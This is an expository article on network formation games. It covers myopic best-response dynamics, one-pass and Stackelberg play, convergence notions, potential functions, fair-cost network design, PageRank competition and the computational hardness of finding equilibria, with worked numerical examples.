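# Best-response dynamics and Stackelberg play in network formation games

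## Network formation games and the ways players can take turns

A network formation game is a mathematical model of how a network arises when nobody designs it as a whole. Each player chooses which links to form and receives a payoff that depends on the resulting network. The players may be people who hear of jobs through acquaintances, firms looking for research partners, countries negotiating trade agreements, or companies that run parts of the internet. *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) distinguishes such cases from networks that a single actor plans, such as an airline's routes.

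Economists wrote the first explicit network formation games in the late 1980s, and computer scientists took them up in the early 2000s, mostly with the internet in mind. Much of the work concerned which networks are stable, meaning that no player wants to change anything. Kawald and Lenzner (2012), in *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation*, observed that nearly all research on their family of games had stopped there, although the internet grew out of an earlier network, ARPANET, through repeated changes by self-interested parties. Players may never reach a stable network even if one exists. Whether they do depends on who moves when, what each player has seen by then, and how far ahead each one looks.

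### Players, links and payoffs

In a game with *n* players, a strategy for player *i* is a list gᵢ of the other players to whom *i* forms a link, and the network *g* consists of all these lists. Each player can choose any subset of the *n* − 1 others. With four players, each has 8 strategies, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible networks. This number grows very fast with *n* but is always finite, and some convergence proofs use little more than this finiteness.

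Write Uᵢ(g) for the payoff of player *i* in network *g*, and g₋ᵢ for the links that everyone else has chosen. A best response of player *i* is a list that pays *i* at least as much against g₋ᵢ as any other list would. An improving move is a weaker notion: any change of list that strictly raises the mover's payoff, whether or not a better change was available. A network is a Nash equilibrium if every player's list is a best response to the rest, so that

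Uᵢ(gᵢ, g₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(hᵢ, g₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative list hᵢ.

If the inequality is strict for every hᵢ other than gᵢ, the network is a strict Nash network, and any player who changed its own links would lower its payoff. In an equilibrium that is not strict, some player can change its links without lowering its payoff, and a process in which players sometimes make such changes may leave the equilibrium.

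These definitions suit links that one player can form alone. A friendship or a trade agreement needs both sides to agree. For such links, economists usually replace Nash equilibrium with pairwise stability, which means that no player would gain by cutting a link and no two unlinked players would agree to form one.

Three models recur in the literature. *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000) introduced one of them, the two-way flow model, in which one player pays for a link and both ends gain access to everyone reachable through it. In its simplest form, a player's payoff is the number of others reached, minus a cost *c* for each link the player bought. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) treats a version in which links vary in intensity.

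In the network creation game, which Fabrikant and colleagues proposed in 2003, players buy links at a fixed price α and want short routes. Kawald and Lenzner write a player's cost as α times the number of links owned, plus the sum of the distances to all other players. In a second version, the distance to the farthest player replaces the sum. A player who cannot reach everyone has infinite cost.

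The fair-cost network design game is played on a given graph whose edges have prices. Each player chooses a path between two points they must connect, and splits the price of each edge on it equally with the other players who use that edge. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues note in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* that these payments exactly cover the cost of the network. As in the network creation game, players minimise their costs, so an improving move lowers the mover's cost.

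In the two-way flow model, if information loses nothing on its way through the network, the only non-empty strict Nash network is a star whose central player buys a link to each of the others. A player who pays for a link into a group of two or more connected players could redirect it to another member and reach the same people, so the original choice is not strictly best. Every link in a strict Nash network must therefore lead to somebody who has no other links, and only the star satisfies this. De Jaegher and Kamphorst (2010), in *Two-way Flow Networks with Small Decay*, attribute this result to Bala and Goyal, who obtained it for very general payoffs, and show that it changes when information fades a little with each step. Members of a group are then no longer interchangeable, because some are better informed than others. Many more networks become strict, including, when there are enough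 players, networks in which some pairs are very far apart.

### Three meanings of "sequential"

Researchers use the word "sequential" for three different arrangements, and a theorem about one does not carry over to the others.

The most common way to model turn-taking in network formation games is myopic revision. Players start from some network and update their links repeatedly, each considering only the others' current links and ignoring how they will react. If every update is a best response, the process is called best-response dynamics. Kawald and Lenzner use this approach to turn network creation into a sequential-move game in which one player moves at a time, only improving moves count, and play stops when nobody can gain. They call the rule that selects the next player the move policy, and the selected player chooses the move. Under their "max cost" policy, for instance, the turn goes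 to whichever player has the highest cost among those who can still improve. Jackson describes an early economic example, due to Alison Watts, in which the network starts empty, possible links are drawn at random one at a time, and the players concerned add or cut the link if doing so benefits them immediately.

In one-pass play, each player moves once, in a known order, after seeing the earlier moves and anticipating the later ones. A game by Currarini and Morelli, which Jackson also surveys, has this form. Each player in turn names the partners it would accept and the payoff it demands, and a connected group forms only if its members together demand no more than the value the group creates. The usual solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a plan for every player that is optimal after every possible history. In a finite game, one finds it by reasoning backwards from the last move.

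Aumann and Myerson published a closely related game in 1988, which Jackson identifies as the first explicit model of network formation as a game. Pairs of players take turns in a fixed order to decide whether to link, and links are permanent. A pair that declined to link may reconsider if a later pair forms a link. This lets one player make a believable threat to link with a third player if, and only if, the other player does. Jackson finds this game hard to analyse beyond very simple cases, and notes that the order of the pairs can affect which network emerges.

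In leader-follower play, or a Stackelberg game, one player commits to an action, and the others observe it and respond. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who in the 1930s analysed markets where one firm sets its output before its rival. With one follower, this is the same as one-pass play with two players. If there are several followers, they may choose at the same time, and the modeller has to specify which equilibrium among them the leader expects.

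A leader differs from a player who revises myopically in commitment as well as foresight. Players who revise can always undo their choices, so a revision process stops only when every player's links are a best response to the others' links. A leader cannot change its links after the others reply. It may still benefit from choosing links for the replies they provoke, even if it would then gain by changing them. The outcome therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game.

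### Two players and one link

Timing matters even in the smallest case of the two-way flow model, where two players can each buy a link to the other. Access to the other player is worth 1, a link costs its buyer 0.5, and a second link adds nothing. The table lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 buys no link | Player 2 buys a link |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 buys no link** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
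| **Player 1 buys a link** | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The two Nash equilibria are the networks in which exactly one player buys the link. Both are strict, because the buyer's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0 if they cut the link, and the other player's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.5 if they added a redundant one. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other buys the link.

Suppose first that both players revise at the same time, starting from the empty network. With no link in place, each can raise its payoff from 0 to 0.5 by buying one, so both buy. With the other's link in place, each can then raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1 by cutting its own, so both cut, and the network is empty again. This two-round cycle repeats forever and gives each player an average payoff of 0.25, which is less than even the player who buys the link gets in equilibrium. Each move is a best response to the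 current network, but the other player's simultaneous move changes that network.

Now let them take turns. Player 1 moves first, buys the link and gets 0.5. Player 2 already has access for nothing, would lose 0.5 by adding a link, and stays passive. Player 1 has no reason to cut, and the process has stopped at a Nash equilibrium in which the first mover pays. (A first mover who foresaw the reply would hold back and leave the second to pay.)

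Moving first can also be an advantage under myopic revision. If both players start with a link, the first to revise cuts its own and keeps access through the other's link, while the other player still bears that link's cost. The starting network and the order of moves together determine which equilibrium the players reach. In this game they always reach one, since it takes at most one improving move from any of the four networks.

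Whether players revise together or in turn also matters in games with more than two players. Lee, Livanos and colleagues (2018), in *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks*, study people who divide limited time among their neighbours in a social network. Each pair meets for the shorter of the two times its members propose. They prove that best responses made one player at a time converge to a Nash equilibrium, and give an example where simultaneous best responses cycle. They add that simultaneous play can cycle even in potential games, where a single number rises whenever a player gains by revising, so convergence is guaranteed when players take turns.

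### What it means to converge

Taking turns removes one source of cycling, but play can still cycle in some larger games. The phrase "the dynamics converge" can also mean claims of very different strength.

The strongest of them for finite games is the finite improvement property: every sequence of improving moves ends, regardless of who moves or which improvement they pick. The last network must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player could still improve. A finite game has finitely many networks, so an endless sequence would have to revisit one. The property therefore holds exactly when there are no cycles of improving moves. The two-player game has the property under alternating play, and Anshelevich and colleagues show that every fair-cost network design game has it too.

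What it means for play to end depends on which moves the rules allow. Kawald and Lenzner consider a version of the network creation game in which a player may buy, delete or redirect only one link at a time. Play can then stop at a network where no single change helps any player. This network is stable in the restricted game, but it is not an equilibrium of the original game if a player would gain by rearranging several links together.

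A game that lacks the finite improvement property can still be free of cycles when players always choose their best move, provided that every improvement cycle includes a move that was not the best one available. A best-response cycle, in which every move is both strictly improving and best for the mover, shows that even players who always choose their best move can cycle. It does not show that they cannot reach an equilibrium, because they might have escaped the cycle if someone else had moved at some point, or if a player with two equally good options had taken the other.

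A game is weakly acyclic if from every starting network some sequence of improving moves leads to a Nash equilibrium, even though other sequences may run forever. It is weakly acyclic under best responses if some such sequence consists only of best responses. In Kawald and Lenzner's classification, this stricter class contains every game with the finite improvement property and is itself contained in the class of weakly acyclic games. They also show that one version of network creation, in which players may only redirect links they own, is not weakly acyclic under best responses. From some starting networks, no sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium, whatever order the players move in.

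If a game is finite and weakly acyclic, players who make only improving moves reach an equilibrium with probability one, provided that at each step every available improving move has some fixed positive probability. From any network, some sequence of at most *L* improving moves leads to an equilibrium, and the players follow it with probability at least *p* > 0. The chance that they have not reached an equilibrium after *m* blocks of *L* steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as *m* grows. However, no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough.

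In the two-player example, even simultaneous revision leads to equilibrium if players revise at random. If each player revises in a given round with probability one half, independently of the other, then from either non-equilibrium network there is a one-half chance that exactly one revises and play stops at an equilibrium. The chance of still being out of equilibrium after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. In a 1996 working paper, Bala and Goyal showed that a communication model converges in the same probabilistic sense. From any initial network, their process settles with probability one on either the empty network or a wheel, a ring in which each player links to the next.

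All this assumes a finite number of networks. When players choose how strong to make their links, there are infinitely many, and players can keep making smaller and smaller improvements for ever. It may then be possible to prove only that the limit points of the process, the networks it comes arbitrarily close to again and again, are equilibria. Balaji, Wankhede and Tallapragada (2026) prove this kind of convergence in *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization*, for players who divide a fixed budget of link strength among their neighbours to gain influence, provided that every player gets infinitely many turns. The network itself may never settle, because a player with two equally influential neighbours can shift its budget between them indefinitely without reducing its influence. The payoffs do settle, since each player has the same influence in every equilibrium. Lee and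 colleagues prove a stronger result for their time-allocation game, where the choices are also continuous, by showing that the players' proposals themselves approach one particular equilibrium.

### What an equilibrium costs

Convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee a good network. Two ratios measure the loss. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, and the price of stability is the total cost of the best Nash equilibrium divided by that same minimum.

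Anshelevich and colleagues show how far apart the price of anarchy and the price of stability can be. In their example, *k* players share the same start and destination, which are joined by two parallel edges, one costing 1 and the other costing *k*. If everyone uses the cheap edge, each pays 1/*k* and no one gains by switching. If everyone uses the expensive edge, each pays *k*/*k* = 1. A player who switched alone to the cheap edge would also pay 1, so no one gains by switching here either. Both networks are therefore equilibria, and the price of anarchy is *k* while the price of stability is 1. If best-response dynamics starts with 100 players on the expensive edge, no player has a reason to move, and the total cost stays at 100 times the minimum.

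Even the best equilibrium can cost more than the optimum. In the two-player case of another of their examples, the players travel from the same point to different destinations. Player 1 has a private route costing 1, player 2 has a private route costing 0.5, and they can share a route costing 1.02. Sharing is cheapest overall, at 0.51 each. But player 2 saves 0.01 by switching to the private route, and player 1, now facing the full 1.02, switches too. The only equilibrium costs 1.5, so the price of stability is about 1.47. In the two-player link game, by contrast, both equilibria give the players a combined payoff of 1.5, the most any network can give, and the order of moves affects only which player pays.

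## Potential functions and the network games that have them

The finite improvement property is hard to check directly. With 20 players who can each link to anyone, there are 2³⁸⁰ possible networks, a 115-digit number, which is too many to trace every sequence of improving moves. A potential function avoids this search. It assigns each network a number that rises whenever a player makes an improving move. In a finite game the number cannot rise forever, so play must stop. Robert Rosenthal used such a function in 1973 to prove that what are now called congestion games always have a Nash equilibrium. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed a general theory of potential functions in games.

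### Exact, ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials

Let Φ(g) be the number attached to network *g*, and let g′ be a network that differs from *g* only in the links of one player *i*. Potentials differ in how closely Φ follows that player's payoff:

- An exact potential changes by the same amount as the payoff: Φ(g′) − Φ(g) = Uᵢ(g′) − Uᵢ(g).
- An ordinal potential changes in the same direction: Φ(g′) > Φ(g) if and only if Uᵢ(g′) > Uᵢ(g).
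- A generalised ordinal potential rises with every improving move: if Uᵢ(g′) > Uᵢ(g), then Φ(g′) > Φ(g).

The condition must hold for every player and every such pair of networks. Every exact potential is also ordinal, and every ordinal potential is also generalised ordinal. When players minimise costs, the signs reverse and improving moves lower the potential.

The two-player link game, in which access is worth 1 and a link costs 0.5, has an exact potential Φ, which is 0.5 when exactly one player buys the link and 0 when neither or both do. A player who buys the first link or cuts a redundant one gains 0.5, and Φ rises by the same amount. Φ does not measure the players' combined payoff, which is 0 when neither buys and 1 when both do, although Φ is 0 in both cases.

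Ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials differ only in how they treat ties. Suppose player 1 gains by forming a link, player 2 then gains by forming one, and player 1 then gains by cutting its link again. Player 2 is now indifferent between keeping and cutting its own link, and cutting it would restore the original network. No improving move remains, so assigning the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four networks in order gives a generalised ordinal potential. No ordinal potential exists, because it would have to rise three times, stay level when player 2 cuts its link, and return to its starting value. The difference matters if players sometimes switch between equally good choices, because one such switch in this game takes play out of equilibrium and back to the original network.

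With any of these potentials, a network that maximizes Φ must be a Nash equilibrium, since an improving move would increase Φ further. Every finite game with a potential therefore has an equilibrium.

### Why every finite improvement property has a potential behind it

Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has the finite improvement property exactly when it has a generalised ordinal potential Φ. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (2026) restates the result in this form. The potential implies the property because Φ rises at every step of a sequence of improving moves, so no network can occur twice and the sequence must end.

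For the other half, we assume the finite improvement property and construct a potential from it. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) does this by counting. Let P(g) be the number of sequences of improving moves that end at *g*, including the trivial sequence that consists of *g* alone. This number is finite because no sequence visits a network twice and there are only finitely many sequences of distinct networks. If a player has an improving move from *g* to g′, adding this move to each sequence that ends at *g* gives a different sequence that ends at g′. The trivial sequence at g′ is not among these, so P(g′) ≥ P(g) + 1. Hence *P* is a generalised ordinal potential.

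In the two-player link game, no improving move leads to the empty network or to the network with two links, so each has *P* = 1. Each equilibrium has *P* = 3, since a sequence can start there or reach it from the empty network or the two-link network.

This construction does not help determine whether a game has the property, because computing *P* requires knowing all the improving sequences in advance. To prove convergence in practice, researchers look for a formula for Φ that they can derive directly from the payoffs. Exact potentials are the easiest to find because there is a test for them.

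### Loops of four moves

If a game has an exact potential Φ, each move changes Φ by the same amount as it changes the mover's payoff. Whenever a series of moves ends at the network where it began, Φ returns to its starting value, so the movers' payoff changes sum to zero.

The converse also holds, and it is enough to check loops of four moves. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, states that a game has an exact potential if and only if the sum is zero around every loop in which player *i* changes strategy, player *j* changes strategy, *i* changes back and *j* changes back.

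To see why four moves suffice, pick any reference network and give it the value zero. For any other network *g*, let the players switch one at a time from their lists in the reference network to their lists in *g*, and let Φ(g) be the sum of each player's payoff change as it moves. This sum doesn't depend on the order of the players. Swapping two consecutive players replaces two sides of a four-move loop with the other two, which leaves the sum unchanged because the payoff changes around the loop sum to zero, and repeated swaps produce every possible order. Now suppose g′ differs from *g* only in the links of player *i*, and let *i* move last on the way to both. The two routes are the same until the final step, so Φ(g′) − Φ(g) = Uᵢ(g′) − Uᵢ(g).

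In the two-player link game, player 1 gains 0.5 by buying a link in the empty network, player 2 loses 0.5 by adding a redundant one, player 1 then gains 0.5 by cutting the first link, and player 2 loses 0.5 by cutting the only link left. These changes sum to zero, as an exact potential requires. If player 2's payoffs were all twice as large, the changes would be 0.5, −1, 0.5 and −1, and the game would no longer have an exact potential. But the same moves would be improvements, so the old Φ would still be an ordinal potential. A game that fails the four-move test may therefore still have the finite improvement property.

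### The fair-cost network design game

Rosenthal's congestion games are games in which players choose sets of resources, and what a player pays for a resource depends only on how many players use it. The fair-cost network design game fits this description. The resources are the edges of the graph, and an edge *e* with price cₑ costs each of its *x* users cₑ/x. Anshelevich and colleagues apply Rosenthal's potential to it:

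Φ = Σₑ cₑ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/xₑ),

where xₑ is the number of players who use edge *e*, and an unused edge adds nothing. Each edge contributes what its users would have paid in total if they had arrived one at a time and each had paid an equal share on arrival.

Suppose one player switches paths, and let *x* be the number of users on an edge before the move. On each edge the player leaves, the sum loses the term cₑ/x, which is exactly what the player was paying there. On each edge the player joins, the sum gains the term cₑ/(x + 1), which is the player's new share. Edges on both paths keep the same number of users. So Φ changes by exactly as much as the player's own cost. The move also changes what other players pay, sometimes by a lot, but those changes do not affect Φ. Every improving move therefore lowers Φ, and play must end at a Nash equilibrium.

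In one example, three players share a start and a destination joined by two parallel edges, an expensive one that costs 3 and a cheap one that costs 1.2. The players are interchangeable, so we only need to count how many use the expensive edge.

| Players on the dear edge | Each pays on the dear edge | Each pays on the cheap edge | Total cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
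| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0 | – | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

When all three use the dear edge, each pays 1, and a player who left alone would pay 1.2. Nobody moves, although everyone would pay 0.4 if all three switched. In terms of the potential, a lone switch would raise Φ from 5.5 to 5.7, by the same 0.2 that the player would lose. The network sits at a low point of Φ that no single player can leave profitably, while the lowest point of all, at 2.2, lies on the other side of the rise. (A player who could commit to the cheap edge would carry the group over it.)

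With two players on the expensive edge and one on the cheap edge, the order of moves decides the outcome. If a player on the expensive edge moves first, it switches and cuts its cost from 1.5 to 0.6. The last player then saves 2.6 by following, and play ends with everyone on the cheap edge. If the player on the cheap edge moves first, it returns to the expensive edge to save 0.2, and play ends with everyone there. Every move on both routes lowers Φ, but the total cost stays at 4.2 when the first of the two players leaves the expensive edge.

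Φ still limits the cost of the equilibrium where play ends. Each edge in use adds between cₑ and H(k)cₑ to Φ, where *k* is the number of players and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so Φ lies between the total cost and H(k) times the total cost. Anshelevich and colleagues start play at a minimum-cost network, where Φ is at most H(k) times the minimum cost. Φ can only fall during play, so the final equilibrium also costs at most H(k) times the minimum. The price of stability is therefore at most H(k). For 100 players, this bound is about 5.2, while the price of anarchy can reach 100.

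A potential function still exists under many changes to the model, because its derivation uses only the number of users on each edge. For example, Anshelevich and colleagues add delays that depend on how many players share an edge, and best-response play must still end, though it can take a very long time.

The game may have no exact potential when players have different weights, such as the amount of traffic they send, and split the price of an edge in proportion to weight. Suppose an edge costs 3 and players 1 and 2 have weights 1 and 2. Each player starts on a private alternative with a fixed cost, which cancels out when the player leaves it and later returns. Player 1 joins the edge and pays 3, then player 2 joins and pays 2. Player 1 then leaves and saves 1, and player 2 leaves and saves 3. Both players are back where they started, but the changes in cost sum to 1 instead of 0, so the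 game has no exact potential.

For two players, a change of units fixes this. Doubling player 2's costs makes the changes 3, 4, −1 and −6, which sum to zero, and does not alter that player's preferences. This agrees with Anshelevich and colleagues' proof that best-response dynamics converges in the weighted game when at most two players can use each edge. With more players, no choice of units works in general. *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics* (Feldman, Snappir and Tamir, 2020) notes that some weighted games have no Nash equilibrium in which each player settles on one path, and a finite game without such an equilibrium cannot have a potential of any kind. Later work on the weighted game, including *Network Design with Weighted Players* (Chen and Roughgarden, 2007), therefore studies approximate equilibria.

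### Which link-formation games have an exact potential

In the fair-cost game, players choose paths through a given graph. When players instead choose links to one another, payoffs can depend on the whole network in complicated ways, and Rosenthal's formula rarely applies. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (Betancourt, 2025) characterises all the link-formation games that have an exact potential when links are directed and one player can form them alone.

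The characterisation applies the four-move test to single links. For any network and any two possible links, the owner of each link changes it, adding it if it is absent and cutting it if it is present. The test adds the first owner's payoff change to the second's. Betancourt calls the payoffs conservative if this sum is the same whichever link changes first. The term comes from physics, where the work done against a conservative force does not depend on the route. A link-formation game has an exact potential if and only if its payoffs are conservative. Testing single links is enough because any larger revision is a series of single-link changes.

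An equivalent condition is easier to interpret. Betancourt splits each player's payoff into values for sets of links. The value of a set is what it adds once all its links are present, over and above what its smaller parts already add. For two links *a* and *b*, the value to player *i* is

Vᵢ({a, b}) = Uᵢ({a, b}) − Uᵢ({a}) − Uᵢ({b}) + Uᵢ(∅),

where ∅ is the empty network. The game has an exact potential if and only if, for every set of links, all the players who own a link in the set give it the same value. The potential of a network is then the sum of these common values over all the sets of links it contains. Players who own no link in a set may value it however they like, since nothing they can do creates or destroys it.

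Betancourt illustrates the condition with firms that trade. A firm pays *c* for each link to another firm, and if two firms link to each other, both gain *v*. The potential is *v* times the number of reciprocated pairs minus *c* times the number of links. If the two firms gained different amounts from trade, say 3 and 2, the condition would fail. With *c* = 1, each would still reciprocate a link and drop one that the other did not return, just as firms with equal gains do. Play between them would still end, but proving it would require an ordinal potential.

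The two-way flow model violates the condition more seriously once it has three players. Suppose player 1 links to player 2, and player 2 links to player 3. Player 1 can reach player 3 only if both links exist, so the pair of links has value 1 to player 1. Player 2 reaches player 1 through one link and player 3 through the other, and gets nothing extra from having both, so the pair has value 0 to player 2. Both players own a link in the pair, but its value to them differs, so the model has no exact potential with three or more players, even though the two-player version has one. Player 2's link to player 3 benefits player 1, but player 2 ignores that benefit when deciding whether to keep the link. Many models of information and influence have such one-sided spillovers.

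Where an exact potential does exist, it also determines how likely each network is in the long run when players make mistakes. Betancourt lets players reconsider one link at a time at random moments, with random shocks added to their payoffs. For a standard form of shock, the long-run probability of each network is proportional to exp(kΦ(g)), where *k* grows as the shocks matter less. When the shocks are very small, the network is almost always one with the highest potential. Such networks need not be the best ones for the players. In the trade example with *v* between *c* and 2*c*, every network made up only of reciprocated pairs is an equilibrium, and each firm earns *v* − *c* > 0 from every partner. But each reciprocated pair adds *v* − 2*c* < 0 to the potential, so the empty network has the highest potential, and small shocks lead to a market with almost no trade.

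### Competing for PageRank

A game based on PageRank, the measure Google made famous for ranking web pages, has a potential even though its payoffs depend on the entire network. A node's PageRank is the share of time spent there by a visitor who moves between nodes forever. At each step, the visitor follows a randomly chosen link out of the current node with probability β, and otherwise jumps to a node drawn from a fixed distribution. In *On a Network Centrality Maximization Game* (Catalano, Castaldo and colleagues, 2025), each player is a node that must form a fixed number of outgoing links and chooses their targets to maximise its own PageRank.

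PageRanks always sum to 1, so whatever one player gains, the others lose. A shared potential might seem unlikely in such a game. The proof that one exists rests on a classical formula for random processes, the Markov chain tree theorem, which gives player *i*'s PageRank as a fraction:

Uᵢ(g) = nᵢ / Z(g), where Z(g) = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₙ.

The numerator nᵢ is a sum over every way of giving each node except *i* one outgoing step so that all the steps eventually lead to *i*. Each such arrangement contributes the product of its steps' probabilities. No arrangement includes a step out of *i*, so nᵢ does not depend on where player *i* points its links. Player *i* can therefore influence its own PageRank only through the denominator *Z*, which is the same for every player. Each player wants to make *Z* as small as possible, given the others' links.

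Taking logarithms gives log Uᵢ = log nᵢ − log Z. The term log nᵢ does not change when player *i* moves, so −log Z is an exact potential for the game in which payoffs are the logarithms of PageRank. Because the logarithm is increasing, −log Z is also an ordinal potential for the original game.

For example, suppose there are three players with one link each, β = 0.7, and jumps are equally likely to land on each node. The visitor then moves to the linked node with probability 0.8 in total and to each of the other two nodes with probability 0.1. In the ring where 1 links to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, every player's PageRank is 1/3, each nᵢ is 0.73, and *Z* is 2.19. If player 1 redirects its link to player 3, who already links to player 1, n₁ remains 0.73 but *Z* falls to 1.70. Player 1's PageRank rises to 0.73/1.70, or about 0.43, because the visitor now often goes to player 3 and comes straight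 back.

Catalano and colleagues show that this preference for nearby targets is general. If a player has *d* links and enough players can reach it, its best response is to link only to nodes that can reach it in at most *d* steps. When each player has one link, this means linking back to a player who already links to it. The resulting equilibria tend to be disconnected or only loosely connected.

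They also prove that when players revise one at a time, in random order, and pick at random among their best responses, play enters a set of Nash equilibria in finite time and never leaves it. Play need not settle on one network. In the three-player case, six of the eight possible networks are equilibria, each with two players who link to each other and a third who links to one of them. Nobody links to the third player, so its PageRank is 0.1 wherever it links, and it may keep switching between the other two. These switches leave *Z* at 1.70 and lead only to other equilibria.

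*The Buck-Passing Game* (2018) proves that a generalised ordinal potential exists for a family of games that includes another PageRank model. Catalano and colleagues point out that games based on distances or flows lack such a potential, except in special cases such as redirecting links within a tree.

### Games that nearly have a potential

A game that narrowly fails the four-move test may still behave almost like a potential game. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a function φ whose change differs from the change in a player's payoff by at most a fixed error α whenever that player alone changes its action. When α = 0, φ is an exact potential.

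With an approximate potential, improving moves may never end, because a move that gains its player less than α may lower φ. Rokade and colleagues therefore assume that a player switches to a best response only if this raises its payoff by more than α + ε, where ε is any positive number. Each such move raises φ by more than ε. If φ always lies between −M and M, it can rise by at most 2M, so play stops after at most about 2M/ε moves. It stops at an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than α + ε by changing its action alone. Rokade and colleagues also prove that if all players adjust at once in small steps, and each player's payoff is concave in its own action, play reaches and stays among outcomes where no player can gain more than 2α.

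These theorems concern players who choose actions, such as how much effort to make, on a fixed network. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, had already linked the existence of an exact potential to symmetry in games with linear best responses. If everyone is equally sensitive to their neighbours, an exact potential requires player *i* to affect player *j* exactly as much as *j* affects *i*. Rokade and colleagues show that in these games α is proportional to the departure from symmetry. For four friends whose influence on one another is nearly mutual, they calculate α = 0.33, when the largest possible payoff is 3.30. Adding one very influential person raises the largest payoff to 12.48 but α only to 0.35, so the guarantee becomes tighter relative to the largest payoff.

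The definition of an approximate potential also applies when players choose links, but it gives a weak guarantee for the two-way flow model. Suppose player 2 starts unconnected and player 3 belongs to a connected group of *m* players. Player 1 links to player 2, player 2 links to player 3, player 1 cuts its link, and then player 2 cuts its link. Player 1 gains access to one person and later loses access to *m* + 1, while player 2 gains and then loses access to *m*. The link costs cancel, and the payoff changes sum to −*m*. The changes in any function φ over these four moves sum to zero, so at least one of them must differ from the mover's payoff change by *m*/4 or more. With ten players, *m* can be 8, so α is at least 2. A threshold rule based on α would then let play stop while a player could still gain access to two more people at no extra cost.

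## How long convergence takes and which equilibrium it reaches

Improving moves must end because each one lowers the potential function Φ, but this gives no useful limit on their number. Play would end within 100 moves if each lowered Φ by at least 1% of its starting value, but a player whose whole path costs very little can lower Φ only slightly, and edge prices in the same network can differ by factors of billions. Panigrahi (2016) notes in lecture slides on these games that a move may change the potential by an exponentially small amount.

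### A network that counts in binary

Anshelevich and colleagues use such differences in price to construct a fair-cost game with an exponentially long run of best responses. The players' moves imitate a binary counter. Each bit has one player whose path represents the bit's value and two helpers, A and B. Every player has only two paths worth considering, path 0 and path 1, because any other route either misses the destination or includes a very expensive edge. Players' paths overlap, so one player's move can make another player's alternative path cheaper.

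Suppose a bit is 0 and all lower bits are 1. To count one higher, the bit must become 1 and the lower bits must return to 0. This happens as follows:

1. The bit's player switches to path 1, which is the cheaper path for a player travelling alone.
2. Helper A can now split the price of an edge with that player, and switches to its own path 1.
3. A's new path overlaps with path 0 of the lower bits' players and of their B helpers, who all return to path 0.
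4. Helper B switches to path 1, where it shares an edge with the bit's player.
5. B's new path overlaps with A's path 0, so A returns to path 0.

The lower bits can now count up from zero again. Two bits need six players and 14 moves. Each further bit adds three players and more than doubles the number of moves, so 60 players can make millions of moves before they stop. Some edge prices grow more than tenfold from one bit to the next, which allows Φ to fall so many times.

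The players take this long only if they move in the order that Anshelevich and colleagues prescribe. Another order might be much faster, and the researchers left open whether a fast order always exists.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Best-response dynamics is only one way to find an equilibrium. A method is called fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. To study whether any fast method exists, computer scientists use a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. The task in these problems is to find a solution that no small change improves, and one can quickly check whether a small change would improve a given solution. A problem is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

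A standard example is the local version of Max-Cut. Given a graph with weighted edges, the task is to split its vertices into two sides so that moving any one vertex would not increase the total weight of the edges between the sides. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that this problem is PLS-complete.

Cost sharing can encode Max-Cut. Each vertex is a player who chooses left or right, and each edge of weight *w* between players *i* and *j* becomes two resources that cost *w* each. Player *i* uses the first resource when on the left and the second when on the right, and player *j* does the reverse. The two players therefore share a resource and pay *w*/2 each if they choose opposite sides, but each pays the full *w* if they choose the same side. Each player wants to maximize the total weight of their edges to the other side, so a Nash equilibrium is exactly a cut that no single vertex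 can improve by switching sides.

In a network, players choose paths rather than the sets of resources used in this encoding, so a hardness proof must also make unintended routes unattractive. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, showed that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete for general congestion games. Syrgkanis (2010), in *The Complexity of Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games*, proved that the problem remains PLS-complete for fair cost sharing, even when the strategies are paths in a directed network. Bilò (2021), in *Computing approximate Nash equilibria in network congestion games with polynomially decreasing cost functions*, extended Syrgkanis's result to undirected networks.

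These results bear on the question that Anshelevich and colleagues left open. A best response in the fair-cost game is easy to compute, because it is a shortest path when each edge's length is the share the player would pay. If some easily computed order of moves always led to equilibrium after a moderate number of best responses, simulating it would solve every problem in PLS quickly, which computer scientists generally assume is impossible. A short sequence of moves to equilibrium might still exist in every game but be hard to find.

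An equilibrium is easy to find in some special cases. If all players share a start and a destination, putting everyone on the cheapest path gives an equilibrium. Syrgkanis also gives a fast algorithm for matroid games, which include games where each player needs any one resource from their own list. The equilibrium it finds costs at most the potential of the cheapest outcome, and so at most H(k) times the minimum cost for *k* players.

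### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Players who ignore small savings do not necessarily settle sooner. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce its cost by more than a factor of α, but a saving that is large relative to a player's own cost may be tiny relative to Φ. A player who pays 0.01 and saves half of it lowers Φ by 0.005, even if Φ is in the thousands.

For fair-cost games, Bilò gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an α-approximate equilibrium if α grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of the number of players, however small. On ring networks, any fixed α above 1 is enough.

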